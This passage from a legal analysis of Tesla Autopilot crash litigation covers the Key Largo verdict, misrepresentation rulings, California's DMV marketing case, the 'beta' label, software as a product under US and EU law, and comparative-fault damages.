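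McGee's testimony also raises a problem with causation. He said he would probably still have expected the car to stop even after reading the manual's warnings. The plaintiffs seemed to offer this as evidence that the warnings were poor, but it could equally mean that no warning would have changed his mind. Tesla repeated its arguments in a motion after the verdict, and Bloom found nothing new in it, according to Insurance Journal.

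### What Tesla told the public

Promotion can undo a warning. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), the California Supreme Court held that a drug company could be liable for promoting an antibiotic so heavily that doctors disregarded its printed warnings. Tesla's public statements contrast sharply with its manual, and the plaintiffs in the Key Largo case similarly argued that the company's marketing contradicted any risk that might otherwise have been obvious.

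| Subject | Tesla's manual | Tesla's public statements |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | Cruise control "cannot detect all objects" | Musk, September 2016: the car knows not to hit something dense, whatever the object is |
| Emergency braking | "It is not designed to avoid a collision" | Musk, September 2016: with Autosteer on, the car would most likely brake to a complete stop |
| The driver's role | The driver must be in control at all times | Promotional video: the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons" |
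| Attention | Autosteer requires "a fully attentive driver" | Musk, 2017: in about two years, owners could sleep while their cars drove |

Tesla had staged parts of the video, and one of its cars crashed during filming. There is no evidence that McGee saw the video, but he said he had probably watched videos online or on Tesla's website, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel.

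Some of the statements were predictions, and others concerned cars that Tesla hoped to build later. For the trial, Bloom excluded statements that were clearly aspirational, forward-looking or only about fully self-driving cars, and allowed those that discussed Autopilot generally. Tesla complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers repeatedly ignored this limit. Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm that reviewed the court docket, noted that Bloom had criticised the plaintiffs for taking Musk's words out of context, which she called "misleading" and "manipulative".

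Her own pre-trial order shows how easily that happens. It summarises a statement Musk made two days before the crash as a claim that Autopilot was so advanced that it did not need driver monitoring. According to the quotation in a footnote, Musk said that Autopilot would need to detect hands on the wheel for at least another six months or so, and predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. That is still a reckless thing for a chief executive to tell people who are supposed to supervise his cars, but it is a different claim. His 2016 statements about braking are better evidence for the plaintiffs because they concerned how existing cars would respond to obstacles.

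The order also misattributes a quotation to the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. Bloom wrote that the chairman, Joseph Simons, had urged the FTC to investigate Tesla's "deceptive and unfair practices", and Marquette Law School repeated this in its commentary. Those words come from a letter that two advocacy groups, the Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog, sent to Simons. The groups announced the letter (2018), and the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported on it. The letter is evidence that people had raised the problem publicly before the crash, but it does not show that the FTC agreed.

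### Whether the name misleads drivers

NHTSA, a federal regulator, considered the name "Autopilot" misleading because it "elicits the idea of drivers not being in control", and said it might lead drivers to trust the automation too much.

Tesla itself commissioned a survey in Germany in which 47 of 675 drivers, about 7 per cent, thought the car could drive itself. Bloom called this a significant number of consumers. It is a small minority, but in a large fleet even 7 per cent would mean many drivers with a dangerous belief. The survey has little bearing on McGee, who knew that the car could not drive itself but overestimated how well it avoided crashes. A question about whether Autopilot would brake for a parked car would have been more useful.

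Cummings conceded that she had no scientific study or empirical data showing that the name confused users, but a 2019 IIHS survey provides some evidence. IIHS gave about 2,000 drivers the names of Level 2 systems and no other information. Forty-eight per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with a third or fewer for each of four other makers' names. This supports the claim that the name encourages overconfidence in people who know nothing else about the product. It does not show how long the effect lasts in an owner who drives 100 miles at a time with the feature on and has been locked out of it 23 times.

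### Who can sue over a misleading claim

Unlike a failure-to-warn claim, which concerns what a company left out, a misrepresentation claim concerns what it said. To establish negligent misrepresentation in Florida, a claimant must prove that the defendant made a false statement of material fact, should have known it was false, and intended her to rely on it. She must also prove that she reasonably relied on the statement and suffered harm as a result.

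Benavides's estate and Angulo could not meet the last requirement, because neither victim had relied on anything Tesla said about Autopilot when they were standing beside a parked car. Their lawyers argued that McGee's reliance should be enough, citing *Bridge v. Phoenix Bond & Indemnity* (2008), in which the US Supreme Court allowed a racketeering claim by people whom the defendants had harmed by deceiving someone else. Bloom replied that *Bridge* did not concern Florida law or negligent misrepresentation, and dismissed the claim.

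This seems harsh, since a bystander is even less able than a driver to protect herself from a company's exaggerations. But the plaintiffs lost little in practice, because they could still use Tesla's statements to show what ordinary consumers expected of the car and whether its dangers were obvious.

A California judge took a different approach in the case of Jovani Maldonado, a 15-year-old who died in 2019 when a Tesla on Autopilot hit his family's pickup truck. Judge Rebekah Evenson of the Alameda County Superior Court ruled that a jury could decide whether the Tesla's driver had relied on false claims by Tesla and Musk, according to the law firm Singleton Schreiber's *Tesla Faces Fraudulent Misrepresentation and Punitive Damages for First Time*. *Tesla Faces Fraud Claims Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (Field, 2025) also reported that the fraud claims could go ahead. Tesla then settled with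 the family, according to FreightWaves' *Tesla settles two California Autopilot suits after recent Florida loss*, so no jury considered the question.

The two rulings do not necessarily conflict. The Maldonados alleged fraud, and Bloom noted that in Florida liability reaches further for fraud than for negligent misrepresentation, because lying is more culpable than carelessness about the truth. A Florida bystander who alleged fraud might therefore have a better chance, but she would have to prove that Tesla knew its statements were false, and probably that the driver had relied on them. McGee would have been a poor witness on reliance, because he did not believe Musk's statements had influenced his decision to buy the car.

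### The *Mendoza* ruling

Reliance is less of a problem when the victim was driving the Tesla. Giovanni Mendoza died in 2023 when his Model S hit a fire truck parked on a California highway, and his family alleged that he had trusted Autopilot because of what Tesla and Musk said about it. Tesla asked for judgment on the pleadings, arguing that the claims would fail even if everything the family alleged were true.

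In *Mendoza v. Tesla, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the misrepresentation claims. He found the name "Autopilot" plausibly misleading, particularly because Mendoza's family alleged that Tesla employees had worried about it and that German regulators had asked the company to change it. He also held that the family could in principle sue over Elon Musk's statements that autonomous driving was "basically a solved problem" and that Autopilot probably drove better than a person. Musk made these statements in 2016 and Mendoza's car was a 2014 model, but Tesla could improve its cars through software updates, so an owner might reasonably have thought the statements applied to his car.

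The most important part of Chhabria's ruling for other cases concerns predictions. A wrong prediction is not normally fraud, but it can be if the speaker claims special expertise and the listener reasonably relies on it. Chhabria thought this could apply to the head of a large car company who had repeatedly told investors and the press that its cars would soon drive themselves. Tesla often defends Musk's statements by saying he was talking about the future, and that defence is weaker if his predictions can support a fraud claim.

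The family still had much to prove. In their complaint, the name was the only representation they specifically alleged Mendoza had relied on. To use any other statement later in the case, they would have needed evidence that he had relied on it. They could not simply point to a long advertising campaign, as smokers have done in suits against tobacco companies. Musk's statements differed in their message, and he made them over six years in which the technology changed rapidly, so some could have been true when he made them and others false.

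Chhabria dismissed a separate claim that Tesla had concealed Autopilot's limitations. A company that tells a half-truth may have a duty to disclose the rest, but the family argued that the name was simply a lie. He let the family try again. Electrek reported that Tesla later settled on undisclosed terms, so the case ended without a finding that the name had misled Mendoza, although Chhabria had found it plausibly misleading.

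Owners who have not crashed have an easier claim in one respect, because they need only show that they paid for something they did not get. In August 2025 another judge in the same court, Rita Lin, allowed some California buyers of the Full Self-Driving package to sue as a group. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drivers Can Pursue Class Action Over Self-Driving Claims, Judge Rules* (2025) reported that she excluded buyers of a cheaper package, Enhanced Autopilot, because claims about full self-driving were not material to their purchase. Tushnet (2025), in *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*, quoted the court as observing that Tesla does not pay for traditional advertising and reaches consumers directly through its website, its events and Musk's Twitter account. That should help buyers argue that they all saw much the same message, but a bereaved family must still show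 what the driver in its case saw and believed.

### California's case against Tesla's marketing

A regulator can act against misleading marketing without waiting for a crash or finding a driver who relied on it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state, accused Tesla of advertising its driver-assistance features as if they made the cars autonomous. WardsAuto dated the first charges to July 2022, but the department gives November 2023, which may be when it filed an amended version.

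The case concerned the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and a sentence Tesla had used since May 2021 describing a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative law judge, who hears disputes between state agencies and the businesses they regulate, found after a five-day hearing in July 2025 that the marketing broke state law. The judge said the naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026).

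The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars for 30 days. The California DMV adopted the findings on 16 December 2025 but softened the penalty (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin.

To comply, Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California. It had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On 17 February 2026 the California DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla would avoid both suspensions. According to Carscoops (2026), Tesla also discontinued the Autopilot feature itself in the United States and Canada.

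Four days before that announcement, Tesla had sued to overturn the ruling. Its lawyers said the department had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. Tesla has already complied with the ruling but still has good reason to fight it, because families suing over a death will want to cite an official finding that the company misled consumers.

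That finding would have helped little in the Key Largo case, because the marketing at issue dated from May 2021, two years after the crash, and the department did not have to show that the marketing had affected anyone's driving. The finding could be more useful to plaintiffs in cases about later crashes, but they would still have to connect the marketing to the driver's conduct. Owners who bought their cars after Tesla added "(Supervised)" will also find it harder to argue that the name misled them. But the new word has the same weakness as the messages on McGee's screen, because it is an instruction to supervise with no warning of what may happen if drivers don't.

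### What the driver agreed to

Tesla's reply to all these claims is that drivers agree to pay attention. In the Key Largo case, the company said it expects customers to follow the warnings in the car and the manual and to obey traffic laws, Fortune (2025) reported. Tesla's website described Autopilot as intended for "a fully attentive driver" with hands on the wheel, according to Fortune (2023). McGee had to accept Autosteer's limits before using it.

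Warnings have helped Tesla defend itself against investors. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected claims that Musk had misled Tesla's shareholders about the safety of its technology. The judges relied partly on Tesla's statements that the cars needed a fully attentive driver. They held that, given those statements, Musk had claimed only that a driver was safer with the technology than without it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025).

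An investor can be expected to weigh a chief executive's enthusiasm against the company's formal disclosures, but a driver on a long commute, when the car seems to drive well without him, has to remember what he accepted on a touchscreen months earlier. After McGee's 23 strikeouts, Tesla could no longer reasonably assume that he would stay attentive because he had promised to.

The agreement is still good evidence against McGee, because he accepted a condition and then repeatedly and knowingly broke it. But Naibel Benavides had not agreed to anything, and McGee could not accept a risk on her behalf. His promise affects her family's claim mainly by increasing his share of the fault.

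## Does it matter that the software was released as a beta?

Tesla labelled Autosteer "beta", the software industry's word for a nearly finished product. A carmaker might cite such a label as notice that drivers use the feature at their own risk, while a victim might call it an admission that the company put unfinished software on public roads. In the Key Largo case, Judge Bloom found that one expert's opinion about the label proved nothing. A beta label neither proves a defect nor excuses one, because the word has no settled meaning among carmakers and reveals little about how the software behaves. It is harder to decide what date a court should judge the software by, since a company can keep changing it after the sale. European law will soon answer that question more clearly than American law does.

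### What Tesla meant by "beta"

Developers traditionally give a beta version to outside users, who look for the remaining faults before the general release. Companies have long used the word more loosely. Google called Gmail a beta for five years, and by the end millions of people relied on it.

Tesla labelled Autosteer a beta from its launch in October 2015, and Musk explained the label in different ways. CleanTechnica's *What Does Tesla Autopilot “Beta” Mean?* (2016) quoted his tweet of 10 July 2016, which defined a beta as any system with less than a billion miles of real-world driving. Ten days later, Musk wrote in *Master Plan, Part Deux* (2016) that Autopilot was "not beta software in any normal sense of the word", because Tesla validated every release internally before customers received it. He said the label was meant to make drivers less complacent and to indicate that the system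 would keep improving, and that Tesla would remove it once Autopilot was about ten times safer than the average US vehicle. At a press conference that year, according to a transcript published by Electrek, he repeated that Tesla used the word to reduce complacency "and not because it is".

Tesla did not keep to the mileage definition. It announced in November 2018 that its customers had driven a billion miles on Autopilot, but Autosteer was still a beta when McGee crashed five months later. If Musk was measuring safety by deaths, a billion miles would also have been too few to prove that the system met his target of being ten times safer than the US average. He cited an average of one death every 89 million miles, so a system ten times safer would have one every 890 million. Even if nobody died, Tesla would need about 2.7 billion miles to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was that low.

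Full Self-Driving Beta began more like an ordinary beta test. In October 2020 Tesla sent it to a small number of people whom Musk called "expert and careful drivers", according to Axios' *We're all guinea pigs for Tesla's latest self-driving tech* (2020). But according to Surf Wiki, a copy of Wikipedia, there were 160,000 testers in the United States and Canada by September 2022, and in November Tesla opened the test to every North American owner who had paid for the package.

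Tesla dropped "Beta" in spring 2024 and renamed the package Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Musk had said almost a year earlier that version 12 would no longer be a beta. In *Tesla Full Self-Driving Comes Out Of Beta, But Must Be Supervised*, InsideEVs asked whether the change was more than a new name. The change had very little legal effect because the feature stayed at Level 2.

### The Key Largo ruling

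Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' forensic engineer, wanted to tell the jury that releasing beta software was itself a design defect. He wrote in his report that Tesla had allowed McGee to take "a significant level of personal risk" by using such software in a car. Tesla called this a "throwaway opinion" intended to prejudice the jury.

Bloom excluded Moore's opinion about beta software in her June 2025 order for the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. An expert who relies on experience must explain how that experience leads to his conclusion, and Moore had said only that his opinion "speaks for itself". He had not explained why beta software is more dangerous than other software, which risks usually come with a beta version of a driver-assistance feature, or how large those risks are. He also had not shown that carmakers agree on what "beta" means. Bloom quoted a dictionary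 definition of a beta as a nearly complete product that is not yet ready for release, but noted that Moore had identified no evidence that Tesla used the word in that sense.

The plaintiffs' lawyers tried to supply the missing explanation by arguing that "beta" meant Tesla had not fully tested Autopilot for safety and had not designed it for roads with cross traffic. Bloom noticed that they were quoting their own complaint, not anything Moore had written or said under oath.

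Moore had claimed that people who test beta software usually have to accept any adverse events. Bloom replied that he had no evidence that Tesla imposed such a condition on its customers, or that the beta version was more dangerous than a finished one would have been.

Bloom still left Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' other expert, free to testify about beta software. Cummings had also discussed it in her report, but Tesla had challenged only Moore's opinion on it. Bloom's decision therefore does not mean that she found Cummings's reasoning on the point any better than Moore's.

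The exclusion was right, given how little Moore had offered. He could have filled part of the gap by quoting Musk's public explanation of what Tesla meant by "beta." But that would have helped the plaintiffs less than they might have hoped. It would have shown that Tesla did not yet consider Autopilot ten times safer than average, and a product can fall well short of that target without being defective. The jury would also have heard Musk's claim about extensive internal testing.

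An expert would do better to examine the software than the beta label. If Tesla had skipped a test that would have revealed a particular fault, and that fault contributed to the crash, the jury would have specific evidence to judge. Courts expect this kind of detail. In a New York case about a touchscreen that had allegedly malfunctioned and made a driver lose control of a 2021 Tesla, a federal judge ruled for Tesla because the driver had no expert (Insurance Journal, 2026). The judge held that claims about complex vehicle software need competent expert testimony to establish a defect.

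### The label as a warning

If Tesla used "beta" to reduce complacency, the label was meant as a warning. It is a poor warning by the standard Florida courts apply, because it does not identify a danger. Someone who knows the word from phone apps might expect occasional glitches, but would have no reason to think the car could drive into a parked vehicle without braking.

Tesla's message to the first users of Full Self-Driving Beta was much better. Tech Brew's *Tesla Releases New Automated Driving Features in Beta* (2020) quoted it: "It may do the wrong thing at the worst time". Tesla also told them to keep their hands on the wheel and pay extra attention to the road. The message warned drivers that the car may make a serious mistake without notice, which the word "beta" does not. It didn't specify which mistakes to expect, but a company still changing its software quickly may not know.

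Neither warning is likely to have worked well. According to Axios, some of the first testers, whom Tesla had supposedly chosen because they were careful, within days posted videos in which their hands were not always on the wheel. No experiment seems to have compared drivers who see the word "beta" with drivers who don't, so its effect on ordinary owners is unknown.

The beta label may even encourage drivers to take over too late. A careful supervisor takes over as soon as the car does something doubtful, while a driver who is testing the software has a reason to wait and see whether it recovers. The company also learns something from the wait, but other people on the road bear part of the risk.

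### Whether users accept the risk

Moore's remark about beta agreements resembles an old legal defence called assumption of risk, under which a person who knowingly accepts a danger cannot sue over it. The defence is weak in these cases, even against the driver. In *Blackburn v. Dorta* (1977), the Florida Supreme Court held that when claimants accept a risk through their conduct, this no longer bars the claim completely. Jurors instead weigh it as part of the claimant's own carelessness.

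A person can expressly agree in a written waiver not to sue. Courts often enforce such waivers for risky sports, but they are much less willing to do so for consumer products. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, neither a seller's disclaimer nor a buyer's waiver defeats a valid claim for an injury caused by a defective new product. A driver who clicks "accept" on a beta notice has probably given up very little of his right to sue. The notice is more useful to the company as evidence that he knew the feature was imperfect and was careless to rely on it.

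None of this binds bystanders like Benavides and Angulo, who had not joined a test. People standing beside a road have no practical way to decline one, and US regulators cannot decline for them before release, because carmakers certify their own vehicles and need no approval to release a driver-assistance feature. NHTSA said in October 2020 that Tesla had briefed it on Full Self-Driving Beta, that it would monitor the technology closely, and that it would act against unreasonable risks.

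Lack of consent does not by itself make the release wrong, since every new driver and every new model of car exposes strangers to some risk. Musk argued in 2016 that Autopilot, "when used correctly", was already much safer than a person driving alone, and that delaying it for fear of bad press or lawsuits would therefore be "morally reprehensible". If he was right about safety, bystanders gained from the early release too.

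His figures could not establish that. He wrote that drivers would soon have covered more than twice 89 million miles on Autopilot. At the average US death rate, one would expect two deaths over that distance, and chance alone would produce one or none about 40 per cent of the time. The public then knew of one death with Autopilot on, which is consistent with a system safer than average, no different, or somewhat worse. The comparison also favoured Tesla, because the national average includes old cars, motorcycles and city streets, while Autopilot users were driving expensive new cars, mostly on highways. His phrase "when used correctly" also leaves out drivers like McGee, whose mistakes are the main danger.

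### The label as evidence of what Tesla knew

A victim's lawyer can also argue that a company would not call software a beta unless it knew of problems. Such knowledge matters for negligence and punitive damages.

Musk's explanations of the word "beta" create difficulties for both sides. If Tesla meant the word in its usual sense, it knowingly sold an unfinished product. If it used the word only to keep drivers alert, the label was not an admission, but Tesla was describing the software to customers in a way its chief executive said was untrue. Neither reading shows that Tesla knew about the danger that killed Benavides, since every software company knows that its products contain faults, whether or not it labels them beta.

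Specific knowledge is much stronger evidence. When Bloom allowed the plaintiffs to ask for punitive damages, she relied on the NTSB's warning to Tesla about unsuitable roads, Tesla's ability to restrict Autopilot, and its public statements about safety. She did not mention the beta label. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla had delayed fixing the problem so that its cars could collect more data. Bloom thought a jury could find that Tesla had recklessly disregarded human life "for the sake of developing their product and maximizing profit". Critics of public beta testing have a similar objection, but the plaintiffs' argument did not depend on what "beta" meant.

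### The recall of Full Self-Driving Beta

NHTSA treated beta software like any other part of a car. It had said in 2016 guidance that software can contain a safety defect just as a mechanical part can, and federal recall law has no exception for products still being tested.

The first recall over how Full Self-Driving Beta drove came in February 2022 and covered nearly 54,000 cars. In some conditions the software let a car roll through a stop sign at up to 5.6 mph. Tesla had deliberately included this function, which copied what many human drivers do, and agreed to disable it after meeting NHTSA officials.

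A year later Tesla recalled the whole system, on 362,758 cars. NHTSA had found that the software could go straight from a turn-only lane, enter a junction with a stop sign without stopping fully, or go through a yellow light without enough caution. It could also respond too slowly to changes in the speed limit. Tesla told the agency that it disagreed with the analysis but would carry out the recall as a precaution. It knew of 18 warranty claims that might be related, but no deaths or injuries. The remedy was a free over-the-air software update. Musk objected that calling this a "recall" was "anachronistic and just flat wrong".

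He had a point about the word "recall", since no owner had to take a car anywhere. But a recall legally obliges the company to report the defect publicly, notify owners and tell the regulator how many cars it has fixed, none of which an ordinary update requires.

The recall also produced useful evidence about beta software, because NHTSA identified particular manoeuvres in particular places. A family whose relative died when a car went straight on from a turning lane could use those findings, but would still have to show that the software was in control and that the fault caused the crash.

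### Is software a product?

Strict product liability applies only to products. The Restatement (Second) of Torts gives a car as an example, and a car is still a product when a computer steers it. It is harder to decide whether software is a product when a company sells it separately. The Restatement (Third) defines a product as tangible personal property, but includes other things if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way to such property.

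To decide whether software is a product, American courts increasingly look at what the claimant says went wrong. They have generally refused to treat ideas and expression as products. For example, they have rejected claims that a violent video game was defective because it inspired a killing. But a fault in how software works is different from an objection to its content. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a man hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the company's app had distracted the driver. A Florida trial court held that the app was a product because the claim concerned its design, not any idea it expressed.

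A federal court in Florida adopted similar reasoning in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her teenage son killed himself. The company argued that the app was a service. Judge Anne Conway held that it was a product for claims arising from the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims arising from the ideas in the conversations. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, took the case to confirm that courts are extending this approach from social media to AI systems. But the decision came early in the case, and other courts need not follow it. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) described courts as still working out how terms like "product" and "defect" apply.

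Driving software is easier to classify as a product than a chatbot is, because it expresses no ideas that free-speech law might protect and it physically moves a car. Tesla now sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised) only by subscription, so it might argue that customers are buying a service. But a crash victim could reply that the product is the car with the software running on it, and that how the owner pays for the software doesn't affect how the car brakes.

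### Why AI errors counted as design defects

The Key Largo plaintiffs had a good reason to call Autopilot's errors manufacturing defects. A claimant alleging a manufacturing defect only has to show that the product departed from its intended design and that the departure caused the injury. The jury does not consider what consumers expected or whether a better design was feasible.

The plaintiffs argued that experts had not yet agreed how to classify mistakes in developing artificial intelligence, and that Bloom should therefore leave the question open. She called the argument "specious", because even with new technology they still had to prove that something had gone wrong in producing McGee's particular car. One of the cases she cited, *Harduvel v. General Dynamics* (1989), similarly distinguished a fault in one unit from a fault in the whole product line, in a dispute over an F-16 fighter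 crash.

The plaintiffs' argument has more merit than her description suggests. Engineers train a neural network on large numbers of examples instead of writing a rule for recognising every parked car, and what the network learns depends partly on which examples they use. If it fails to recognise a Tahoe from the side, nobody chose that result. In this sense the software departs from what its makers intended, much as a badly cast metal part does.

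But all bad designs fail to do what their designers wanted. The intended design here is the pattern from which the maker copies each unit. With a neural network, that pattern is the trained network, and every car with the same version and hardware has an identical copy. Engineers also make design choices when they select the training data, decide which tests the network must pass, and set the confidence level required for the car to brake. A court can ask whether they should have chosen differently.

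Treating every unexpected error as a manufacturing defect would make a company pay for each one, even if its software made fewer errors than any feasible alternative. There is a case for this as a way to spread the cost of accidents, but a legislature should make that choice openly, and relabelling design flaws as manufacturing defects is a poor substitute for legislation.

Some software faults are manufacturing defects. A download might corrupt a file on one car, or a factory might install the wrong version for a car's cameras. To prove such a defect, a claimant needs to know exactly what software was on the car when it crashed, and the maker usually holds that information.

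### Updates and the date of judgment

American product liability law assumes that a product leaves the maker's control once, and under Florida's rules, defects and the state of the art are judged as of when the product was made and sold. This works for a product like a table saw, which the maker doesn't alter after sale, but Tesla can change how a car steers and brakes years after selling it, so it is not obvious when the car should count as made.

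Suppose Tesla builds a car in 2019, sends it an update in 2024 that makes it brake later for stopped traffic, and the car then crashes. Tesla could argue that the car had no defect when it left the factory. The victim could reply that the update was itself a product, and that it was already defective when it left Tesla's control in 2024. The victim's argument is more convincing, because otherwise a company could avoid strict liability for any danger it introduced after the sale. On this view, jurors should also judge the update by what was feasible in 2024. McGee had owned his car for only three months, so his case did not depend on whether an update is itself a product.

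The question is harder when the company does nothing. American courts do not usually require a maker to improve a product it has already sold. The Restatement (Third) recognises a duty to warn buyers about some dangers discovered after the sale, but generally no duty to recall the product unless the government orders it. That made sense when an improvement meant bringing thousands of cars into workshops, but it makes less sense if the company can send every owner a tested fix overnight at little cost. A victim can still sue in negligence over the failure to act, although she may have to persuade a court to extend the existing rules.

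Federal courts generally do not let a claimant use a fix made after the accident, such as a software update, to prove a defect, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. A court may admit the fix for another purpose, such as proving that it was feasible if the company disputes that. Tesla argued before the Key Largo trial that its December 2023 recall of Autopilot was inadmissible. Bloom found enough other evidence to let the claim for punitive damages go ahead.

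### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles several of these questions by statute. It replaces a 1985 directive but keeps strict liability. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether on a device or in the cloud. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

A beta label does little to protect a company under the directive. A company places a product on the market when it first supplies it commercially, even free of charge, so software sent to customers as a beta is covered. The company also cannot exclude liability by contract, so clicking "accept" would not waive a driver's claim. The court asks whether the product provided the safety that people are entitled to expect. A clear statement of the software's limits could affect that expectation, but the word "beta"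 on its own should not affect it much.

Under the directive, if the maker keeps control of a product after the sale, a court judging whether the product was defective can also take account of the time up to which the maker had that control. A company can usually escape liability for a defect that appeared only after it put the product on the market, but not if the cause was an update, or the lack of one, within its control, as the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart* sets out. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so the maker does not have to give every old car the latest features. But a carmaker that left a known braking fault in place would find it hard to argue that the car had been safe when it left the factory.

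Victims will also find it easier to prove their case. They can ask a court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, according to the European Parliament, once they have presented a plausible claim. If the maker fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, listed further presumptions:

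- A court may presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.
- It may presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
- It may presume either or both if the claimant faces excessive technical difficulty even after disclosure, and shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

The maker can rebut all of these. In a crash like McGee's, it would deny any obvious malfunction, because the software had worked as designed. The rule on technical difficulty would probably help the victims more. They would still have to show that a defect was likely, but not explain exactly why a neural network failed to respond to a parked car. The disclosure rule might help most, because Benavides's estate and Angulo spent years trying to get the car's data from Tesla.

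The maker of a defective product also cannot reduce what it owes a bystander just because someone else was at fault too. If McGee's crash had happened under these rules and a court had found Autopilot defective, Tesla would have owed the victims full compensation and could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee.

Makers keep one important protection, the development-risk defence, which means a company is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Countries may keep or drop this defence. Freeman and colleagues found that Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and six other countries had kept it, sometimes with exceptions for particular sectors, while Finland's draft law left it out. The defence should rarely succeed in crashes with stationary vehicles, since makers have known about that weakness for years. It might succeed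 where a neural network failed in a way that no available test would have revealed.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to Jones Day's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted*. Most cars now on European roads will therefore stay under the old law at first, though some may come under the new one through updates. DataGuidance explained that when an update substantially modifies a product, the law treats the modified product as newly placed on the market. A small correction would not qualify, but an update that let an older car steer itself through city streets might, if it created risks that the maker had not originally assessed.

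The directive does not apply directly, so each country also has to pass its own law. By mid-August 2026 Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so, and Freeman and colleagues listed eight others with published bills. Germany passed its act on 8 October and published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an article on an Austrian technology blog. Austria had only a ministry draft on 4 December, with no government bill before parliament. Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules, although it is outside the EU, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

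If a country misses the deadline, a victim there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. The country's courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may have a claim against the state for failing to act. For a while, two people injured by the same software version could therefore have different rights depending on which country they were in.

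## How do courts divide fault and damages?

When several parties cause one injury, an American jury assigns each a percentage of the fault, and state law determines how those percentages affect what each party owes. In August 2025 the Key Largo jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. Tesla owes about $243 million under the judgment, mostly because the jury imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla alone. In most states, a driver who was 67 per cent at fault would recover nothing if he sued Tesla over his own injuries.

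### Comparative fault

American courts once denied compensation to claimants whose own carelessness had contributed even slightly to their injuries. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia still apply this rule, called contributory negligence, to most negligence claims. The other states have adopted comparative fault, which reduces the award by the claimant's share of the fault.

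Under pure comparative fault, a claimant who was 90 per cent to blame can still recover the other 10 per cent of the loss. California and New York follow this rule. Most states use a modified form, which gives the claimant nothing past a threshold. Some set the threshold at 50 per cent, while others cut off only claimants who are more than 50 per cent at fault. Here is what a driver with a $10 million loss would recover from a carmaker that bore the rest of the fault:

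| Driver's share of fault | Pure | Modified, nothing at 50% or more | Modified, nothing above 50% | Contributory negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $6 million | $6 million | $6 million | Nothing |
| 50% | $5 million | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |
| 51% | $4.9 million | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 67% (McGee's share) | $3.3 million | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

These rules matter a great deal in driver-assistance cases because, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver. The driver's share of the fault normally counts against his family when it sues. In a state with a threshold, the family could prove that Autopilot was defective and still recover nothing because the jury blamed the driver slightly more than the company.

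Florida has changed its rule since the crash. It followed pure comparative fault when Benavides's estate sued in 2021, so McGee could have claimed a third of any losses of his own. In March 2023 the legislature barred claimants who are more than 50 per cent at fault from recovering damages, including in product liability suits. If the same crash happened in Florida today, injured bystanders could still recover from Tesla, but McGee could not recover for any injuries of his own.

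Jurors have no obvious way to compare a driver's carelessness with a car's defect, since a maker can be strictly liable without having been careless. The California Supreme Court acknowledged this difficulty in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978) but trusted juries to make the comparison. The American Law Institute's later Restatement on apportioning liability (2000) suggests considering how risky each party's conduct was, what each knew about the risk, and how closely the conduct was connected to the harm. McGee deserved a large share of the fault on those factors, because he knew he was not watching the road and could have braked. But a jury could reasonably have assigned him 80 per cent or 50 per cent instead, and each percentage point was worth $1.29 million in compensation.

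### The verdict in numbers

The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million, according to Tesla's post-trial motion. The estate's part of the award covered two people, apparently Naibel Benavides's parents, since Florida lets parents of a child under 25 claim for their own grief.

| Claimant | Lawyers requested | Jury's figure | Tesla's 33% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leon (through the estate) | $30 million | $35 million | $11.55 million |
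| Benavides (through the estate) | $25 million | $24 million | $7.92 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $54 million | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Total | $109 million | $129 million | $42.57 million |

The $200 million in punitive damages brings Tesla's total to $242.57 million, which most reports round to $243 million. The $329 million in the title of Bolado (2025), *Tesla Tries To Undo $329M Autopilot Crash Verdict*, is the figure before the reduction for McGee's fault.

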